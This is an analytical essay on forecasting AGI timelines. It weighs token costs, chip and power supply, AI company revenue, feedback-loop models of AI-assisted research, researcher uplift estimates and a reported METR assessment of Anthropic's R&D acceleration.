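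AISI's measurements offer some support. The successful attempts that used the fewest tokens still needed more of them on tasks that take people longer, and AISI describes the relationship as roughly proportional. But its rounded examples, millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's, imply that token use rises faster than the length of the task.

On this evidence, high cost seems more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it. A delay of a year or so would hardly matter to a ten-year forecast, but it could decide whether a forecast for 2028 comes true, so forecasters should say whether an AGI that costs more than a skilled worker counts. If agents' costs rose faster than their horizons for two or three years in a row, that would be strong evidence against a forecast of affordable AGI by 2028 and moderate evidence against a ten-year one.

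### Tools and teams of agents

Tools let a model hand off work it does badly. It can run a program instead of doing arithmetic itself, or keep notes instead of relying on recall. The gains can be sudden, as when better memory settings tripled scores on ARC-AGI-3, but each is available only once. An agent that already has a browser and a good memory has to improve in other ways.

Companies can also run many agents at once, most simply by having them all attempt the same problem and keeping the best answer. In a July note on ways of measuring ability, METR (2026) quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming system. Its success rate rose from almost nothing to over 15% with 1,000 attempts, and to over 30% with a million, a thousand times as many. The companies also need a way to recognise the right answer. Where no program can check the results, common ways of choosing among attempts stop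 helping beyond a few hundred attempts.

Dividing a project among agents works better if its parts are independent. If 80% of a project can be split up and the rest has to happen in order, ten agents finish it 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast. The time agents spend coordinating and fixing one another's mistakes lowers these figures.

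Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. METR (2026) compared the agents in its NanoGPT experiment to apple pickers who quickly clear the lower branches but can't reach the higher ones, so sending them back achieves little. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so extra agents would soon have been waiting for chips. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but doubts that the agents would have found much larger improvements with a better one.

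Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply spending about 4,000-fold, so the growth has to slow soon. If the agents' success rates on a fixed set of tasks stop rising when it does, bigger budgets probably produced much of the earlier improvement. That would be moderate evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast, but weak evidence against a ten-year forecast because better models could restart the rise.

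### A better model, better tools or a bigger budget

A company usually changes all three when it releases a new agent, and the headline score combines their effects. Testers can separate them by changing one at a time. Suppose they get these results:

| Model | Tools | Budget per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | $10 | 30% |
| Old | New | $10 | 45% |
| Old | New | $100 | 55% |
| New | New | $100 | 60% |

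The score has doubled, but the new model accounts for only five of the 30 points. The share credited to the model can depend on the order of the changes, because a new model may be much better than the old one at using a large budget. Testers should therefore also run the new model with the old tools and the small budget.

METR's note describes other useful comparisons. Testers can compare what each model spends to reach a fixed score, or find the budget at which a human becomes better value than the agent, as METR did for NanoGPT. That budget is especially informative while people still do better on long, expensive projects. Once agents do better at every budget, there is no such crossover point, and testers would have to compare what humans and agents spend to reach the same score.

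The token budget used in testing affects measured trends as well as scores. For models from the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress in cybersecurity was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. Forecasters would therefore need to rule out larger token budgets before treating a faster trend as a sign of AGI.

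For a 2027–2028 forecast, the size of an improvement matters more than its source, since a system that did nearly all cognitive work would be AGI even if much of its ability came from an enormous budget. The source matters more for a ten-year forecast, because a company can't keep multiplying its budget for a decade.

### What happens when compute growth slows

Suppose that each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last. The time between gains is then

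years per gain = log 10 / log g

where g is the factor by which computing power grows each year.

| Yearly growth | What it represents | Years per gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Leading training runs since 2020 | 1.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Sales of AI chips since 2024 | 2.5 |
| 1.5-fold | Flat spending, with chips improving as they have since 2016 | 5.7 |
| 1.3-fold | Flat spending, with chips improving more slowly | 9 |

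The 1.5-fold figure comes from an Epoch AI comparison in which Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as a chip from 2016.

Spending can't grow at recent rates for long. *METR Time Horizons* notes that continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year for four years and 1.3-fold a year for the next six, the decade brings 2.3 tenfold increases, 70% of them in the first four years. Growth of 2.5-fold a year throughout would bring four. If present methods can reach AGI, they will probably do so while computing power is growing fast, which is why many forecasters put much of their probability before about 2030.

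A forecast with this shape has to be lowered more if the period passes without AGI. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 45% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2030, a 15% chance between 2031 and 2036, and a 40% chance of coming later or never. If 2030 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 60% to 15/55, or 27%. If the forecaster had spread the same 60% evenly over the ten years, it would fall only to 47%. A forecast of AGI in 2027–2028 would already have failed by the end of 2030.

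The example leaves out better algorithms, which get more from the same chips. If they tripled effective computing power every year, a gain would take 1.1 years before the slowdown and 1.7 years after it, a much milder change than in the example. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so progress there would probably slow too. *METR Time Horizons* adds that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in computing power, which suggests that progress depends less on chips than many people believed. Forecasters who accept this have less reason to concentrate their probability before 2030.

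### Chips, power and money

In October Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The first year of Rubin sales will be a better test. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, puts the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million in August 2026, on course for 200 million by the end of 2028.

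The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If a company held a tenth of the world's supply and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need the entire supply within five years. Its growth would have to slow before then, even if chip sales kept growing at the same pace.

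Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents reread long records of their work, so they depend heavily on a chip's memory and on fast connections between chips, both of which Nvidia's Blackwell chips greatly improved. Epoch AI expects slower growth because, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), moving to the best Blackwell chips multiplied capacity per chip by eight, but the next generation should add only a factor of about 2.2. A fall to threefold growth in 2027 would therefore be unsurprising and should hardly change any forecast. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one real model the hardware achieved about half of what Epoch AI had calculated.

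AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts of power in late 2025, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, and less than half of that reached the AI chips. Power has not stopped construction so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that the United States will find enough power. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Large numbers of finished chips waiting for electricity would be evidence against his view.

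Revenue is a useful test because it pays for chips and shows whether customers find the models worth buying. By Todd's count, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But in December Fortune reported, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months. Two months at one company are far too little to show a plateau, especially if customers are moving to a rival or the company lacks the chips to serve them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

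**Finance.** Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on lenders and investors. This autumn's fall in AI shares therefore matters more than it would have two years ago. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

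Share prices are a poor measure of technical progress. Reuters linked the November fall to worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. None of these worries is about the models' abilities. The fall will matter to AGI forecasts if companies respond by cutting their orders for 2027 and 2028.

| Result | 2027–2028 forecast | Ten-year forecast |
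|---|---|---|
| Chips sold in 2027 provide less than 1.5 times the computing power of those sold in 2026 | Weak evidence against, since earlier chips keep working | Moderate evidence against |
| Capacity to run agents less than doubles in the year to mid-2027 | Moderate evidence against, if the forecast needs vast numbers of AI researchers | Weak evidence against |
| The largest data centre at the end of 2028 is no bigger than today's | Weak evidence against | Moderate evidence against, unless companies link several sites |
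| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn no more at the end of 2027 than now | Strong evidence against, unless they lack chips or keep their best models private | Moderate evidence against |
| AI shares halve again, but orders for chips keep growing | Almost no evidence | Weak evidence against |

### A halt in funding and a plateau despite funding

If investors withdrew in 2027 and companies stopped buying chips, progress would slow, but that would not show that the methods had failed. Companies would still have the chips they had bought, and a 2027–2028 forecast could still come true if those were enough. Otherwise AGI would come later. If a forecaster had spread a 60% chance of AGI evenly over ten years, delaying every possible date by three years would lower the chance within those ten years to 42%, without changing the chance that AGI arrives eventually. The delay could grow if the slump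 lasted, because AI chips become outdated within years, while railways and cables from earlier booms stayed useful for decades.

A plateau despite funding would be much stronger evidence against the forecast. Suppose that by mid-2029 the leading companies had ten times today's computing power and had used it on all four methods, yet their models were hardly better at long, real tasks. A forecaster might give that outcome a 10% chance if AGI arrives within ten years and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Seeing it would lower the forecaster's probability of AGI within ten years from 60% to 23%. A plateau that was clear by early 2028 would leave a forecast of AGI in 2027–2028 with almost no support.

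Plotting performance against computing power, as well as against date, helps distinguish a funding halt from a plateau. In a funding halt, models stop improving because computing power has stopped growing, but further increases would still improve performance about as much as before. In a plateau, performance stops improving even though computing power keeps growing. A deliberate pause by the companies would look like a funding halt on such a chart.

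A plateau in progress and a halt in funding can also occur together, because investors who see no progress will stop paying for it. If models had stopped improving for a year while budgets were still rising, a later funding crash would not excuse the forecast's failure. If the money ran out first, the methods would remain untested at the larger scale. Outsiders can estimate chip purchases well enough to date a halt in funding, but a plateau is harder to prove because companies rarely publish how much computing power went into a particular model.

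## When AI-assisted research would speed itself up, and when it would stall

When growth in computing power slows, more of the progress will have to come from better software, which AI may be able to write. Better AI does better research, which leads to better AI, but this research will speed itself up only if each improvement helps by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without such an explosion.

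### Loops through software, chips and revenue

The fastest feedback loop is in software. AI finds better algorithms, and the company developing it uses them to get more capable AI from the same chips. Each cycle takes weeks or months, because researchers have to run experiments and then train a new model.

AI can also help design chips and run the factories that make them, but this loop is much slower. A new design usually takes a couple of years to reach data centres in large numbers, and a new factory takes several years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for a lag of a few years between extra research effort and new technology, and argues that the lag would delay very rapid progress but not prevent it.

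Money creates another feedback loop. Better models earn more and attract investors, and companies spend the proceeds on chips and data for the next models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is already happening inside AI companies. Investors can speed it up by paying in advance, but making the chips and building the data centres still often takes a year or more.

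Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a feedback loop with elasticities, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, AI progress accelerates even without more people or chips from outside. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out without other loops. Adding revenue loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1, enough for acceleration, though much of it would have to wait for new chips.

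A 2027–2028 forecast depends mostly on software progress, since companies have already designed most of the chips they will use in 2028. Over ten years, slower feedback loops, such as using AI to design better chips, have time to repeat several times.

### The equation for the software loop

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be software efficiency: if A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Apart from a constant,

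growth rate of A = (research effort)^λ / A^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of a company's research effort.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. If β is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), and each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is 13% less time if r = 1.2 and 23% more if r = 0.7. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

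| Total gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32-fold | 23 months | 30 months | 47 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 35 months | 60 months | 182 months |

At r = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take only 46 months in total, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in less than four years. Real software would reach some limit, but it might improve enormously before then.

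An accelerating loop (r = 1.2) and a stalling one (r = 0.7) hardly differ in their early doublings. The first two doublings take 11 months at r = 1.2 and 13 months at r = 0.7, a difference that today's measurements could easily miss. The first four take 20 months and 34 months, respectively. Even if AI took over all AI research tomorrow, outsiders would probably need about two years of data to tell whether the loop was accelerating or stalling.

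### How large r is

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to have tripled each year. They assume the same of research effort, since staff and computing power for experiments have both grown at roughly that rate. This gives r = 1, the threshold between acceleration and stalling.

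The uncertainty on either side of that line is large. The table below lists estimates of yearly efficiency gains from studies that Cunningham and colleagues review. The last column shows what each estimate would imply if effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
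| Initial training, estimate used for r = 1 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to such tools, but if it were 5% during six months of such growth, and everything else grew at the usual pace, r would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

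Doubling software efficiency also doesn't necessarily double research effort, because AI still does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore convert efficiency gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then convert those points into research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for effort to double. Engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has added around 9% since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold. If r is 1, the loop has a strength of about 0.6.

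By this calculation, AI progress is not yet speeding itself up, but the loop has been getting stronger. The result depends heavily on r. Using the tenfold estimate of efficiency gains, and changing nothing else, would roughly double the loop's strength to about 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and the 9% relies on people's estimates of their own productivity.

Other economists and writers are more doubtful. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by Luis Garicano and Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder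 to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate if research effort grows fast enough.

If r were known to be 0.7, that would be strong evidence against a 2027–2028 forecast that relies on an explosion in software, and weaker evidence against one that expects AGI from the present pace alone. It would be weaker evidence still against either kind of forecast if the timeline were ten years, because growth in chips can keep progress going even when the software loop can't sustain itself.

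### Steps that AI can't speed up

If AI speeds up 60% of the work in a research project tenfold and does not speed up the rest, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
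|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

Most of the speedup in research comes when AI takes over the last few steps that people still do, so modest gains today are poor evidence that gains will stay modest. But those steps may also be the hardest to automate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI can improve. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability lets AI do tasks that previously only people could do. If people still have to do 40% of the tasks, and no task can substitute for another, even a thousand times as many AI researchers could not speed up research more than 2.5-fold. In this model, a 1% advance in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 1, doubling the technology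 level cuts that share from 40% to 20% and raises the cap to fivefold. If μ is 0.5, the share falls only to 28% and the cap rises to about 3.5-fold.

Patel thinks AI may manage the remaining steps quickly. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI recently became so good at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains that people had missed. If he is right, AI could make a lot of progress without much taste in choosing problems. But it might also use up the easy gains and then slow down.

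Software can itself produce this pattern, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55%, and reducing its use to zero would cut the total to 50%. Progress looks very fast for a year and then stops. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can get at most twice as fast. AI will probably help most with parts like this, where it can measure every improvement immediately, and less with designing new kinds of model.

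### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Researchers usually test a new way of training models by training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments and other training runs. If AI gave the company a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers might have nothing to run their experiments on.

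How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows what adding researchers would achieve with the same computing power, if the two inputs started out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.3-fold progress | 266-fold |
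| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 (impossible to replace) | No gain | No gain |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power from AI companies' behaviour. If computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers and companies shift heavily towards it, the two are probably good substitutes. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI could speed up its own development without many more chips. In an alternative model, the elasticity is close to zero, and progress stalls unless computing power grows too.

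The models differ in how they treat the growing size of experiments. If a company has ten times as many chips as before, but a test on an AI model of the latest size also needs ten times as many, the baseline counts a tenfold increase in computing power, whereas the alternative counts no increase in useful experiments.

Whether AI-assisted research speeds itself up or stalls depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can save computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, catching bugs before a run starts, stopping bad runs early and using more efficient software. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and researchers have to train the large model to find out which.

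The data can't settle whether research labour and computing power can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu had only rough measures of wages and of the computing power used for research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, calls their findings inconclusive. A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra chips. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If neither can replace the other, managers should answer that doubling only one would achieve almost nothing.

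A good experiment that found an elasticity near zero would remove most of the case for a software explosion in 2027 or 2028. It would weaken a ten-year forecast less, but that forecast would then depend on growth in chip supply, which most forecasters expect to slow after 2030.

### From worker uplift to pace of progress

People often quote a figure for how much more productive AI makes researchers as if progress had sped up by the same amount. Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

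pace of progress = ⅔ × U^0.55 × E^0.45 + ⅓

U is uplift, and E is the computing power available for experiments, as a multiple of its usual trend. The exponents reflect Greenblatt's guess about how much each contributes to better algorithms. In this formula, algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress. Larger training runs account for the remaining third, and faster researchers don't make those runs any larger.

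With E at 1, an uplift of 4 raises the pace of progress to about 1.75 times the old rate, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. Lifland and colleagues likewise point out that their figure of 1.7 refers to pace, which is a much larger change than a 1.7-fold uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold uplift would raise the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate, and reaching 1.7 times would take an uplift of about 3.7.

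Research speeds up even less if AI accelerates only one kind of work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up of engineering raises the overall pace by only 15–20%, because engineering is just one part of what researchers do.

The exponent for labour matters a lot. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent for labour | Pace with an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
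|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

A company that spends its money well puts more into the inputs that help most, so an input's share of spending should roughly equal its exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. That suggests an exponent at the lower end of Greenblatt's range, where even a large uplift has a modest effect. Anthropic was more cautious still, estimating in its documentation for Mythos that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times the fourfold figure its staff reported. Greenblatt thinks a 40-fold uplift would far more than double the pace.

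"Uplift" also has several meanings. Greenblatt's formula uses serial uplift, which means that everyone works faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Hiring more people helps less, because they have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. A tenfold speed-up on last week's tasks doesn't count as a tenfold uplift either, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

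Tadepalli avoids some of this confusion by asking what researchers would give up to keep AI. On Greenblatt's assumptions, a company with a sevenfold serial uplift should rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than lose its best AI. Few researchers would probably agree to that. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its latest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that both imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise the pace of progress by only 10–12%. Because the survey compared two AI models, it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

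### What eight times as much code implies

Researchers can also estimate uplift from what people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and first author of the 2025 study of time horizons, worked out what such a figure would imply.

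Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that they now produce eight times as much code, and that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. In the simplest model, uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's original share of their time, or 8^0.5 = 2.8. The extra code must be of some use, because researchers who were waiting for something else would not have bothered to write so much of it. If code were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would move most of their time to that other work. AI would then have to make coding at least 20 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the time it saved would be very valuable. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount. Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 across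 a wide range of assumptions about how well code replaces other work.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Eight times as much code implies an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% as roughly the middle of what colleagues found reasonable.

The code may also be worth less than before. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code were 1.8 times as wordy as before, and AI helped less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2. People also build things because AI makes it easy. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

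Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR think it gives too much weight to a single measure. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa expects the pace to double at an uplift of about 3.5, because Kwa counts only the speed of research, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Forecasters who propose a doubling of the pace as a test need to specify whether they mean the pace of research alone or of AI progress as a whole.

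### Davidson's explosion and METR's steady growth

Tom Davidson's toy model, which reaches superintelligence in about a year, assumes that software improves explosively without more chips. For that to happen within a year, r in the equation above has to exceed 1 and the first doublings have to be quick. At r = 1.2, fitting ten doublings into a year would require the first to take about two months. If the first took six months, all ten would take almost three years. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027–2028 therefore needs a fast start as well as a self-sustaining loop, and nobody knows how many doublings superintelligence would take.

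METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, shows how AI could automate nearly all AI research without any explosion. It has eight parameters and two main equations:

growth of software = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log(C × S) − log E₀))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the human labour available for each remaining task. E₀ is the level of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks. As software and chips improve, f rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, σ, and v sets how quickly it rises.

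For example, if AI can do half the tasks and 1/v is 3, raising that share to 99% takes roughly a millionfold increase in C × S. If software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, the product grows 13-fold a year, and the increase takes about five and a half years. The full model lets these rates change over time and gives a median date in 2032.

Kwa pessimistically assumes that AI never automates everything and that no task can substitute for another. Within Kwa's parameter ranges, the software loop is too weak to sustain itself and depends on continued growth in computing power. The model still produces 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. A stalling software loop would therefore seriously weaken the case for Davidson's scenario, but not for a forecast of AGI within ten years, provided that companies keep adding chips.

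The model was partly a response to the AI Futures Project, whose simulation has 33 parameters. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too loosely defined to determine the parameter that precisely, and that direct measures of uplift would give narrower estimates. The AI Futures Project moved towards uplift in August.

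The model's simplicity also has drawbacks. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and based many of its inputs on educated guesses. It leaves out research taste, so it can't show what happens after AI becomes better than people at choosing experiments. Kwa also couldn't test it against the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

METR's results depend most on how fast improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Both would have to be near the unfavourable end of their ranges to push the date past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress hits a wall. Kwa defines a wall as growth in chips and staff slowing around 2030, nobody finding a better architecture, and companies running out of new things worth buying. "Any reasonable model" is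 too strong for a conclusion that rests on guessed ranges, but the definition of a wall is useful because outsiders could check most of it by the early 2030s.

### Signs of a stalling loop

Greenblatt's formula offers one way to detect a stall. If uplift rose from 4 to 8 while computing power for experiments stayed on trend, progress should speed up from about 1.75 to 2.4 times the old rate. If the pace didn't change, either the reported uplift was wrong or something other than labour was limiting research. Another way is to calculate r from the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If research effort grew tenfold in a year and software efficiency still only tripled, r would be about 0.5.

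| Result | 2027–2028 forecast | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort grows tenfold during 2027, but software efficiency only triples | Strong evidence against, if it relies on a software explosion | Weak evidence against |
| Uplift doubles during 2027, but the pace of progress stays the same | Strong evidence against, if it relies on a software explosion | Weak evidence against while chip supply keeps growing |
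| AI keeps making existing code faster but finds no better ways to train or design models by the end of 2028 | Moderate evidence against | Weak evidence against |
| At the end of 2028, people still have to do as large a share of research tasks as now | Nearly a refutation for the superhuman AI researcher | Moderate evidence against |
| Through 2031, efficiency gains shrink each year even though AI does most of the research | Already refuted if AGI has not arrived | Strong evidence against if growth in chips has slowed too |

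A forecaster might give the flat pace in the second row a 10% chance if AGI is going to arrive by the end of 2028 and a 40% chance if it isn't. Seeing that pace would then lower a 50% forecast to 20%. For a ten-year forecast, the 10% might instead be 30%, since chips could still bring about AGI in that time even at a flat pace, and a 50% forecast would fall only to 43%.

Rapid growth in computing power for experiments could hide a stall in AI's contribution to research, and a shortage of chips could be mistaken for one. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling that computing power raises the pace 1.24-fold even if AI contributes nothing. To separate AI's contribution from the effect of computing power, outsiders would need companies to publish their yearly spending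 on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and the computing power used for each new model.

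## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as it had been until a year earlier, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in research. The pace might not have doubled, or it might have doubled mainly for other reasons. Most forecasts of AGI in 2027–2028 now rely on both claims, while a ten-year forecast could still be right if both were false.

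### What METR saw and concluded

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, records of who had contributed to which advances, the computing power used for training, spending on agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

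METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, explains why a large acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find and depend on growth in computing power, so a company that wants to go much faster would normally need far more of something else. METR nevertheless reached these conclusions:

| Question | METR's answer | What outsiders can check |
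|---|---|---|
| How much faster has Anthropic's capabilities index risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The scores, but not the unreleased models |
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Little beyond the index |
| How much of today's acceleration comes from AI? | About 80%, very uncertain | Some interviews and polls, but not the main reasoning |
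| Will anything block further progress in the next 12 months? | METR found no significant bottleneck, with low confidence | Almost nothing |

The 80%, from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. METR attributes less of the early acceleration to AI and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

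The second row of the table has a wider range than the first because it is a judgement about all the evidence, including doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project hold this judgement.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose how far they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

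Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations but no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. These are good reasons to take the conclusion seriously, but the researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together. METR also changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the 11 weeks, so its finding that nothing will slow progress next year is the weakest of the four.

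### How the figure depends on the comparison

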